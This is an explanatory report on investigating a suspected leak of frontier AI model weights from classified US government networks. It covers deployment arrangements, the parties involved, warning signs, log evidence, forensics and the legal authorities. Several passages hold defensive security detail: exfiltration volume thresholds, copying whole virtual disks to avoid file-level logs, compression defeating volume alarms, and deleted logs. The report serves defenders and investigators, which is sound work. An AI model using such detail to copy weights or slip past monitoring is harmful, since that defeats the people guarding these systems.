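# Investigating a Suspected Leak of Frontier AI Model Weights from a Classified Government Network

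## Frontier model weights on classified networks and the parties who hold them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Most people use them over the internet, and the models run in commercial data centres. US defence, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies also use them on classified networks, which have no ordinary connection to the internet and admit only people with a security clearance. Computers on these networks cannot send questions to the developer's data centre, so a full copy of the model has to be kept in a closed part of the network, called an enclave.

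If there are signs that model weights have leaked from a classified network, it is not obvious who should investigate. The agency that owns the network controls access to it, but a cloud company may own the machines and keep their logs. The developer knows the model best but may have no login to the network. If a foreign power could be behind the loss, the counterintelligence services also have a claim to investigate.

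### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that hold what the model has learned, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper that proposes government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as a single computer file and says that gaining it is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", which slightly overstates the case. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the federal government's readiness for AI crises, cites a more careful claim from the research institute RAND that in some cases, though not all, the weights let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The thief still needs suitable chips and people who can run them, and the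 copy loses value as developers release stronger models.

Even so, losing one copy is worse than losing most documents. A leaked document discloses a fixed set of facts, so the people who assess the damage can read it, work out what the other side now knows and change their plans. Whoever has leaked weights can put new questions to the model for years on private hardware, with no developer watching the traffic or closing accounts, and can pass the file on to others. The developer's safeguards offer little help because many of them are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so a thief could strip them and redistribute the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" on models whose weights are public. He meant models that developers publish on purpose, but a thief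 with a stolen copy is in the same position as someone who downloaded a public one.

An agency's copy of a model may be nearly identical to one that serves paying customers elsewhere. In that case, the file's presence on a classified network does not obviously make its contents classified. The answer may be different if the agency has tuned its copy on secret material. Documents rarely cover this issue, though much of the argument over who leads an inquiry depends on it.

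A weight leak here means any loss of control over a copy of the weights, whether by theft, insider action or mistake. Using a running model with a stolen password is not a leak, because the weights stay where they were. Neither is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and needs only ordinary access to the target. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The press often calls such campaigns theft, as Kelley (2026) did in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, but the accusation does not imply that anyone in China holds a copy of those models.

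### How a model reaches a classified network

Public sources show three arrangements, and an investigator needs to know early on which one applies, because it settles whose door to knock on.

Large cloud companies build separate data centre regions for classified work, where government agencies can rent space. Oracle says it operates ten regions dedicated to the US government and its customers (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*), including some for Secret and Top Secret work and for special access programmes, which admit only cleared people on a named list. Microsoft used such a cloud in 2024 to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to US intelligence agencies. In this arrangement, the weights sit on the cloud host's machines in its own building, and the model's developer may be a different company.

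A model can also reach a classified network as a component of another company's product. The prime contractor, which holds the contract with the agency, may bring in the developer as a supplier. Anthropic's Claude, including the Claude Gov versions built for national security customers, reached classified networks through partners in this way. In November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Claude would be available inside Palantir's software at Secret level, on Amazon's cloud. The military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence and targeting, later relied on Claude. Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon and the government agency were therefore all part of the chain between the model's engineers and its users.

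The remaining route is a government-owned machine. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Venado moved to a classified network later that year, and on 28 August 2025 both Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3. Researchers from Los Alamos share the machine with researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA oversees all three laboratories for the Energy Department.

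The government owns the computer, but a company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so the people who run it may not be government staff. Microsoft's role in the installation is unclear from OpenAI's announcement, and an investigator would want to know whether Microsoft staff ever handled the file.

| Arrangement | Example | Who physically holds the weights | Who runs the machines |
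|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host's classified region | GPT-4 in Microsoft's cloud for intelligence agencies | The cloud host | The cloud host |
| Prime contractor's platform | Claude inside Palantir's software | The cloud host under the platform (Amazon Web Services) | The cloud host runs the hardware, the prime contractor the platform |
| Government-owned machine | o3 on Venado | The laboratory | The laboratory's managing contractor (Triad), for the NNSA |

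The developer appears in neither of the last two columns. It made the weights and usually still owns the rights in them, but others hold the file after delivery. The parties' legal duties also vary. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*, a law-firm note, advises companies selling AI to the military to establish whether their product will run in an agency's environment, a prime contractor's, one the customer controls or one the provider hosts, because the requirements differ.

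### The agreements of May 2026 and what came after

Venado belongs to the Energy Department, but most of the recent growth has come in the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that later became the basis of the tools on its classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of this paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on a classified network, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The public record therefore contains very little information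 about whether or how these contracts address a suspected leak.

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). By 4 May the list Edwards gave also included Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact Levels are the Defense Department's labels for how sensitive the information in a cloud environment may be. Level 6 is for Secret material, and the department uses Level 7 for environments above that. Impact Levels do not apply to a machine like Venado.

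Among the eight companies, OpenAI and Reflection develop models, Oracle chiefly supplies cloud regions, and Google and Microsoft do both. A single company could therefore own the leaked model and operate the machines it leaked from. That would reduce some of the negotiation over access, but the company would also be examining its own conduct.

Anthropic was not on the list. It had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous weapons. The department refused, then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said the months-long move off Claude was about 90% complete on classified systems. He said the rest was due by the end of the month and the Maven and Palantir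 work had finished long before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reported his remarks that Maven's users now had OpenAI's and xAI's models. So the prime contractor's route is still in use, but with models from other developers. When Michael spoke, Anthropic's challenge to one of the two legal grounds for the designation was still before the federal appeals court in Washington.

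Michael did not discuss in his remarks why the changeover matters for a leak inquiry. When a network stops using a model, the old weights stay on its disks and in its backups until someone deletes them, and someone has to be able to prove the deletion. If a suspected leak were traced to one of those retired copies, investigators would need help from a developer that no longer works with the department and is fighting it in court.

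GenAI.mil, the department's best-known AI service, operates at the unclassified level, so it raises none of these questions. It had more than 1.3 million users by May. It has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If model weights leaked from GenAI.mil, mostly ordinary federal rules would govern the search for them.

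### The parties to an inquiry

The agency owns the network and is responsible for what happens on it. It may be the Defense Department or one of its components, an intelligence agency, or, in the case of Venado, the NNSA. It decides who may enter the enclave, and the same legal powers let it open its own inquiry. It has mission reasons to keep the model running, which can conflict with freezing everything to look for evidence.

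The network's cyber defenders watch for intruders and respond when they find one. In the Defense Department, they work under US Cyber Command. They will usually be the first to see an alarm and handle the evidence, so their early choices, such as whether to copy a machine's memory before shutting it down, limit what later investigators can learn.

The cloud host runs the data centre region where the weights are stored. It has physical custody of the disks, and its cleared staff administer the systems that the agency's own systems run on. As a result, it has records that nobody else has, and its employees are possible suspects.

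The prime contractor holds the contract with the agency and connects the model to the software that people use. It knows which accounts and programs could reach the model and what requests they normally sent. Its contract is often the only formal link between the agency and the developer.

The developer trained the model, so its engineers can tell better than anyone whether a file found outside the network is their model, and which version. How much they can see of the delivered copy depends on clearances and contract terms. The developer also has the most to lose commercially and has other copies to protect.

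Counterintelligence services look for foreign intelligence officers and the people who work for them. The FBI leads inside the United States, and the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own services. These agencies may prefer to watch a suspect quietly for months, which conflicts with a developer's wish to know immediately whether its model has leaked.

### The public record of weight theft

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That statement excludes leaks that were not thefts, such as that of Meta's LLaMA, which spread across the internet in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. It also excludes thefts that are not public, and an agency that lost a model from a classified network might well classify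 the loss.

The clean record also does not show that the weights are safe. Bengio and colleagues doubt that data centres could hold off the most capable attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to twelve months to protect against 31 ways of getting at weights. Those controls are aimed at organised criminals and insiders. Foreign intelligence services, the most likely attackers of a classified network, are harder to stop.

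No case made public by mid-November 2026 changes this picture for frontier models or government networks. The closest case involves a commercial company, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October it found that an intruder had used its internal credentials to reach customer accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that later that month attackers broke into a cloud provider hosting some of the company's development machines, and on 24 October used that access to run their own job there. On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (secrets are passwords and digital keys) for a limited set of accounts, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers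 of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

It is fairly well established that some customers' unfinished models were exposed, since Fireworks admitted it against its own interest after an investigation by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Press reports leave open whose models they were and whether the intruders copied the files or only gained access to them. Greig described a financially motivated criminal group, and Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack access to AI models and resell it, so the intruders may not have been after weights. Nothing in these accounts points to a frontier developer's finished model or to a government system.

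According to 杨, Fireworks' first bulletin, on 9 October, reported no sign that anyone had touched model data. The company took a month to correct this, even though it could examine its own systems freely and had professional investigators working on them. An early assurance from a classified network is less reliable than that bulletin was, because fewer people may examine the network and each needs permission.

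## What raises the suspicion and what evidence the network holds

Fireworks at least knew that an intruder had got in. Investigators on a classified network may start with less, such as a transfer nobody can account for or a remark about a colleague. Many of these signs have an ordinary explanation. The first job is to check that explanation quickly while preserving the records that would matter if it turned out to be wrong.

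### Signs of a possible leak

Automated monitoring is the most likely way to catch an unusual transfer. The agency's cyber defenders would usually see it first, or the cloud host's staff if the traffic stayed on the host's own equipment. An enclave that answers questions in text sends out little data, while frontier models take up terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes). RAND (2024) expected the models' size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor. But administrators also move weights for legitimate reasons, such as making backups, copying the model to a second site, replacing failed machines and loading new versions. To clear a transfer, someone has to find the work order behind it and check that the weights went only where the order said, with no extra copies.

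An unexplained read of the weight files can raise suspicion even if nothing has left the enclave. The software that runs a model typically reads those files when a server starts, then keeps the weights in memory while it answers questions. Storage administrators at the agency or the host might notice if a person's account opened the files on a day when no server restarted. But backup programs and virus scanners also read files in bulk, and an engineer tuning the model on agency data has to open its weights. Checking the read against the job schedule should account for most of these cases, though a read by an account whose owner was on leave is harder to explain.

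The person responsible for classified media may not notice that a disk or backup tape is missing until the next stock count, perhaps weeks after it disappeared. Somebody may have destroyed it and forgotten to fill in the form, or moved it to another safe. If it really is missing, investigators need to know what was on it. Storage systems often spread a large file over many disks, so a single disk may hold only fragments, and a thief cannot read an encrypted disk without the key. The network's logs are of little help, because carrying a disk out of a building generates no traffic.

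Tips about insiders tend to reach a supervisor or a security officer, who may know nothing about the network. The informant may have a grudge or may have misread legitimate work, which is easy to do where the need-to-know rule stops people from telling colleagues why they opened a file. The security office can ask whoever assigned the work whether it was legitimate.

Dismissing a tip too quickly can also do harm, as the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) showed. The agency set up the task force after WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools in March 2017, which the task force called the largest data loss in CIA history. The task force concluded that an employee had stolen the material, and that the agency had failed to recognise warning signs or act on them in a coordinated way. The agency's medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and its line managers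 did not always share what they knew. An agency could make the same mistake if it hands a tip about a model's weights to the network team alone.

A model outside the network that behaves like the one inside is the sign of a leak that the agency is least likely to spot itself. The developer, an outside researcher or an intelligence service would probably notice first. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in January 2024. Both became known because the files were circulating online. A foreign service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it private, so this sign may never appear.

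When it does come, it proves little on its own. The developer may sell almost the same model to the public, and a copy could have escaped from one of its commercial data centres. There may also be no copy. Anthropic says that two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. According to the business site Inc. Russia, Anthropic counted about 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, sent through 5,380 fake accounts, and more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. If Anthropic's figures are right, some people who thought they were testing a Chinese model in those weeks were testing Claude.

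Another possibility is ordinary resale of access to a model. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other models. Such a service can respond exactly like a model on a classified network even if nobody has stolen the weights.

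### Unauthorised use and distillation

Press reports often use "leak" for unauthorised use of a running model. The best-known example from 2026 concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous for general release. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

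The follow-up by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, explains that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from a startup called Mercor. The group sent questions to a model that stayed on its servers, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported no indication at that point that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that Anthropic's own systems had been breached.

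An agency can end unauthorised use of a model by closing an account, but it cannot call back a leaked copy of the weights. Investigators look for unauthorised use in logins and the questions people asked the model, and for a leak in records of who read or moved the weight files. An intruder who has stolen a password may go on to look for the weights, so proof of unauthorised use is a reason to check the storage logs as well.

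Distillation is further from a leak, because an imitator can train on a model's answers without taking anything from the classified network. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that six Chinese firms have extracted, since late 2024, billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A billion tokens is around 750 million words, or a few gigabytes of text, so even a large campaign can involve far less data than a frontier model's weights.

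The signs of distillation are in the developer's customer records and would not appear in an enclave's logs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the advisory, including accounts that run day and night without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. A distilled model may pick up the habits of the model it was trained on, which may be the commercial version of one that an agency also holds. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, so if Kimi K3 answers like Claude, distillation is enough to explain it. Someone has to test the model itself to tell whether it is an imitation or a stolen copy.

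### What each record can prove

No single log would show a theft of weights from start to finish, so investigators have to combine records that different people keep for different reasons.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage access logs | Which account or program read the weight files, when, and how much | Who was using the account, and where the data went next |
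| Cloud administration logs | Who created accounts, changed permissions or copied whole disks | What people did inside the agency's own systems |
| Records of transfers between networks | What crossed an approved connection, how large it was and who authorised it | Anything that left by another route |
| User activity monitoring | What a person opened, typed or copied on a monitored computer | Activity on computers without the monitoring software |
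| Removable-media and door records | Which device someone plugged in, and who entered a room | What the device held, unless the system also logged the files |
| Disk images | Files, traces of deleted files, and the times of changes | Reads that changed nothing on the disk |
| Memory images | Programs running and connections open at that moment | Most of what happened before the last restart |

Storage logs can miss a copy made below the file level. If an administrator duplicates an entire virtual disk, nobody needs to open the weight files in the ordinary way, and the action may appear only in the cloud administration logs. Those logs usually belong to the host, and the contract and the law determine who may demand them. Door records are less detailed, but they can link an account to a person, which a storage log cannot do if people share passwords. On the CIA network that lost its tools,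 users shared system administrators' passwords, so a complete log could have identified the account without identifying the thief.

When the model first entered the classified network, someone should have recorded its size, its version and the person who brought it across. This delivery record is easy to overlook, but it gives investigators a starting point for counting the copies. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) advise investigators to search every stage of a system's life, whichever stage they suspect. In an enclave, that means searching backups, versions saved during tuning, and the original model the engineers started from. Each may be on a different storage system with its own logs. Staeves and colleagues also point out that traces in a computer's operating system can survive when others are missing.

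The party best able to interpret the evidence may not be the one that holds it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigator's access largely determines what they can conclude. In their scheme, the model's owner has the fullest access, including the weights, the training data and the records of how it built the model. A company that uses someone else's model has only logs and settings, and an outsider can only question the model and see its answers. They acknowledge that real access is often more fragmented. In a classified deployment, for example, the agency and the host have the weights and the logs, but the developer has the training records and most of the knowledge of the model.

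### An example: moving one terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to move the file. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take twice as long.

Suppose an insider copies this file over such a link from the enclave's storage to a workstation, and from there to a portable drive. The storage log should record an account reading the weights from beginning to end. Network equipment that counts traffic between machines should show a connection running at full capacity for more than two hours, to a computer that normally receives text. Used space on the workstation's disk would grow by a terabyte. If the workstation has monitoring software, it should record the copying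 and identify the drive. The door system should show who was in the room. Investigators would first need to check that the clocks on all these systems agree, since an error of a few minutes could point to the wrong person.

Normal use would send far less data out of the enclave than copying the weights would. The CIA's task force equated 180 gigabytes with 11.6 million pages in Microsoft Word, which makes 1 TB about 65 million pages. If 1,000 users each received 100 pages of answers a day, the model would take nearly two years to send out that much. Defenders could therefore set the alarm threshold for outbound traffic far below 1 TB and still get few false alarms.

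The alarm is harder to set inside a data centre, where links can be a hundred times faster. At 100 gigabits per second, copying all the weights takes 80 seconds. A check every five minutes could miss that, so it is safer to add up how much each account has read.

Defenders can also use hardware that limits the rate of output, which RAND includes among its measures for protecting weights from the standard operations of leading state-sponsored hackers. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same file would take more than nine days to leave. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. Harm to users seems less of a concern for an enclave that sends text to a known number of cleared people than for a public service with millions of customers.

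Compression makes any alarm based on data volume less reliable, because a thief may not need to move the full file (e.g. Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*).

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators work from a forensic image of the disk, an exact copy that includes the space where deleted files used to be, because even switching a computer on changes some of its files. They also calculate a hash, a short string of characters derived from the contents, for both the original and the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is faithful, and anyone can repeat the calculation later.

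Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing the weights too. If someone recorded the file's hash on arrival, investigators could confirm that the file in the enclave is the one the developer delivered.

Chain of custody is the written record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. Without one, a defence lawyer can argue that somebody altered the evidence, and the agency, the host and the developer can each question the others' findings. Classification makes the record harder to keep. An image of a Secret disk is itself Secret, so it can go only to cleared examiners with a need to know, in a facility approved to hold it. These requirements may rule out the developer's usual forensic firm.

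Some evidence disappears within seconds, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to first collect the most short-lived evidence they can reach. Computer memory loses its contents when the power goes off, logs last until the system overwrites them, and weight files may sit on a disk for months. Their paper mainly concerns AI systems that have done harm, so they give high priority to the model's internal state while it was answering. That state would reveal little about a theft. The server's ordinary memory would be more useful because it might still hold the thief's program, an open connection or an encryption key.

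Logs last longer, but organisations delete them after a retention period, which may differ between systems. The CIA's task force believed that the theft took place in spring 2016, and the agency learned of it in March 2017. Logs from that spring kept for only 90 days would have been deleted months before the agency knew to look for them. Any inquiry should therefore give an early instruction to stop automatic deletion at the agency, the host and the prime contractor. This can happen before the parties agree on who may read the logs. If they negotiate access first, they may lose a day of old records for each day of negotiation.

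### Missing logs and logs that show nothing

"We found no evidence that anyone copied the weights" can mean that investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or that they had no records to search. Officials need to know which before they decide whether to warn the developer or replace a system.

A log with no suspicious entries is useful evidence if it covers the right place and time. If the storage log is meant to record every read of the weight files, an investigator can test it by reading one of the files and checking that a new entry appears. If the entry appears, and the log has no gaps or suspicious reads over the period in question, then probably no one copied the weights through that storage system, although someone could have copied them from a backup tape in another building.

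A missing log does not by itself show whether the weights leaked. The organisation may never have kept one, or may have deleted it on schedule. A full disk or a faulty software update can also stop a system from recording. The worrying possibility is that someone deleted the log deliberately, so investigators should look closely at a gap that begins and ends around one administrator's shift. RAND recommends hardware protection for monitoring logs, which would stop a person with administrator's rights from simply editing them.

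The CIA network shows how little investigators can establish without logs. The network was officially accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time, but it had no user activity monitoring and no robust record of server activity. The task force could say only that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and it described its conclusions about the scope and timing of the loss as "educated assumptions". It also admitted that the CIA might still have been unaware of the theft if the thief had given the material to a foreign state and nobody had published it. A stolen frontier model could easily go to a foreign state without being published.

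The task force had to rely on indirect clues. It judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, a folder of finished tools. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export, and WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions of tools that were in it. This reasoning is sensible, but it only concerns what WikiLeaks held. The employee may still have taken Gold, since the upper estimate of the data taken, 34 terabytes, is large enough to include it.

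The report dates from 2017, and its recommendations were meant to correct these failures. The public record does not show whether the enclaves that now hold frontier models have the monitoring that the CIA network lacked. An investigator should therefore ask which logs exist, and from what date, before relying on anyone's assurance that the logs show no sign of a leak.

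## The agency that owns the network and its cyber defenders

The agency that owns a classified network holds most of the authority to test its logs, stop the deletion of old records and take servers out of service. The main rules are in a federal statute, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 and a presidential directive of 2016, none of which mentions model weights.

### The federal statute and its exceptions

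The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of every agency responsible for protecting the agency's systems and for detecting, reporting and responding to incidents on them. For ordinary civilian systems, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, oversees agencies' policies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, collects incident reports on these systems and, in an emergency, can order agencies to fix or disconnect them.

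National security systems fall outside most of that supervision. Defense Daily lists the main kinds in the legal definition: systems used for intelligence, national security cryptology or the command of military forces; systems that are a key part of a weapon; and systems critical to a military or intelligence mission. The statute also covers any system that the government protects at all times under its rules for classified information. A Secret enclave that holds a frontier model therefore qualifies even if its users only ask the model to summarise reports. An unclassified system can also qualify if intelligence analysts use it for their work.

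FISMA exempts national security systems from nearly all the powers that OMB and the Department of Homeland Security have over civilian systems, including CISA's emergency orders. It transfers OMB's oversight of the most sensitive military systems to the Secretary of Defense, and of the most sensitive intelligence systems to the Director of National Intelligence. The head of the agency that operates a national security system remains responsible for protecting it, under standards that the president directs.

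CISA does not lead on a classified network because Congress gave it no power there. To lead there, it would also need staff with access to each secret programme, since responders see whatever is on the machines they examine. CISA may still hear of a leak, because agencies must share incident information with its reporting centre as far as the rules for national security systems allow.

### The NSA director as National Manager

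The president's standards for national security systems changed in 2026, and an incident plan written before then may cite the wrong ones. National Security Directive 42, from July 1990, had made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the "National Manager" for these systems. National Security Memorandum 8 followed in January 2022 (White House, *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community*, 2022). It let the director issue binding instructions to other agencies and required them to report to him on how they were handling an incident, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *President Biden Signs Cybersecurity National Security Memorandum*.

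The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, rescinded both documents. It kept the NSA director as National Manager, with the power that matters most in a suspected leak. When a substantial enough threat is known or reasonably suspected, the director may send an agency an emergency directive to take "any lawful action with respect to the operation" of the system. This power extends to systems that someone else runs on an agency's behalf, so it covers a cloud host's classified region and a contractor-run machine such as Venado.

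A directive must be meant to protect the network. The director could probably order an agency to isolate an enclave, close an account or preserve its logs, since the route the weights took out may still be open. It would be harder to use this power to search for the missing copy, because finding it would not make the network safer.

The director's other powers are weaker. He can recommend how to respond to incidents that affect national security systems across the government, give technical help to owners who ask for it, and request information from agency heads. He can also examine a system for weaknesses that a foreign service might exploit, as long as he tells the owner's chief information officer. The memorandum does not mention the owner's consent. Together, these powers let the NSA tell an agency to secure its network, but they do not put the NSA in charge of finding out what happened.

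The Committee on National Security Systems can also issue directives about a suspected threat. A National Security Council staff member chairs it. Its members act through the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the federal government, and through the NSA's deputy national manager. CISA's director can only recommend someone to advise them. If the leak came from a Defense Department enclave, that department's chief information officer would help decide whether to issue a directive against it.

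The rules on who must report what were also changing. The memorandum gave the National Manager 60 days to propose new reporting standards, the committee another 60 to adopt them, and agencies another 60 to rewrite their own policies. If everyone used the full time, agencies would finish around 9 December 2026. The new reporting duty applies only to incidents above thresholds set by the standards. A threshold based on damage to a system could miss a leak of weights, because copying a file leaves the original intact and the network working normally.

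The memorandum also requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and make it available to the National Manager. The inventory only has to give the number of systems, so the NSA would not necessarily know which enclaves hold a copy of a given model. This is one of the first things it would need to know if a copy leaked.

### Presidential Policy Directive 41

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016, after hackers had breached the government's personnel office and the Democratic National Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 41*. The directive, which the White House published as *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), divides the response to a cyber incident into lines of effort that run at the same time. The FBI leads "threat response", which includes investigating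 at the site, collecting evidence and attributing the incident. The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means helping the owner protect its systems and limit the harm. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. An affected federal agency handles its own operations, staff and legal duties.

The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) sets different rules for military and intelligence networks. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat response and asset response on the Defense Department's network. Without this exception, the FBI would lead the investigation of a leak from a military enclave and CISA would help contain it. The Director of National Intelligence manages both kinds of response for the intelligence agencies' shared defences, through the Intelligence Community Security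 Coordination Center. Other agencies give support "as appropriate". The FBI still has its own legal power to investigate espionage, because the directive leaves every agency's existing authorities unchanged.

The owner of a civilian federal network keeps primary authority over the affected machines if the incident affects only its own operations. If several agencies are affected, the owner still decides when to restart its system, after a written recommendation from OMB and the lead agencies. The annex has no separate rule for classified networks that belong to civilian departments, such as those at the weapons laboratories.

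PPD-41 may not apply to every leak. It defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network". A technician who walks out with a backup tape may never touch the network, so that kind of leak could be a matter for security officers and counterintelligence from the start.

The agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for an incident likely to harm national security, foreign relations or the economy, as a leaked frontier model probably would. Any two agencies that regularly sit on the White House's Cyber Response Group can request one, and the coordination group can include private companies. Each member keeps control of its own machines and people, so the group cannot make an agency open its enclave to a developer or anyone else.

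PPD-41 still appears to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. In a draft update of the national incident response plan, CISA (2025) still relied on the coordinating bodies that the directive set up. Citing four unnamed people, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the White House planned to re-examine the directive. The White House memorandum of June 2026 did not repeal PPD-41, and the memorandum's final provisions rule out changing other presidential directives by implication. Then in late November an unnamed White House official announced a reorganisation of cyber policy teams through the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). The White House could have revised the directive without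 publishing the change, so anyone who plans to rely on it should first ask the National Security Council's staff.

### Who acts on three kinds of network

The table applies these rules to the networks most likely to hold a frontier model.

| Network | Who contains the incident | Who does the forensics | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, such as an Impact Level 6 enclave | The military service or agency that owns the enclave, under the direction of the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command | The owner's cyber defenders, with the Defense Cyber Crime Center's laboratory if a criminal case is likely | The Cyber Defense Command, then the department's chief information officer |
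| Intelligence agency | The agency itself, with the Intelligence Community Security Coordination Center coordinating | The agency's own cyber and security staff | The Coordination Center, then the intelligence community's chief information officer |
| Energy Department laboratory, such as Venado at Los Alamos | The managing contractor, on behalf of the NNSA | The contractor's and the department's responders, with the NSA if they ask for help | The NNSA and the Energy Department, then the federal chief information officer |

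The last column is partly an inference. The June memorandum lists the National Manager and the three chief information officers as possible recipients of reports but does not match them to agencies, so the table pairs each network with the official who oversees it. The FBI may do its own forensics on any of the three networks if it opens a criminal case.

The Cyber Defense Command is part of US Cyber Command. It took its present name in 2025 and was previously a headquarters for defending the Defense Department's network. It directs the military services and agencies that run the department's networks, and can tell all of them to block an intruder's route or check for the same weakness. When it was renamed, its commander also ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates much of the department's shared network. Under that arrangement, if weights escaped through the agency's equipment,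 the same officer would be responsible for both the equipment and the response.

The command's defenders work from CJCSM 6510.01B, a manual that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012. Reports go from the local network to the services' defence centres and then to Cyber Command. Under the manual, responders are to contain an incident and to acquire and preserve data from the affected machines before analysing and repairing them. They are also to coordinate with law enforcement and counterintelligence. These instructions suit a weight leak well enough, but containing the incident can conflict with preserving a server's memory, so someone has to decide in the first minutes which to prioritise.

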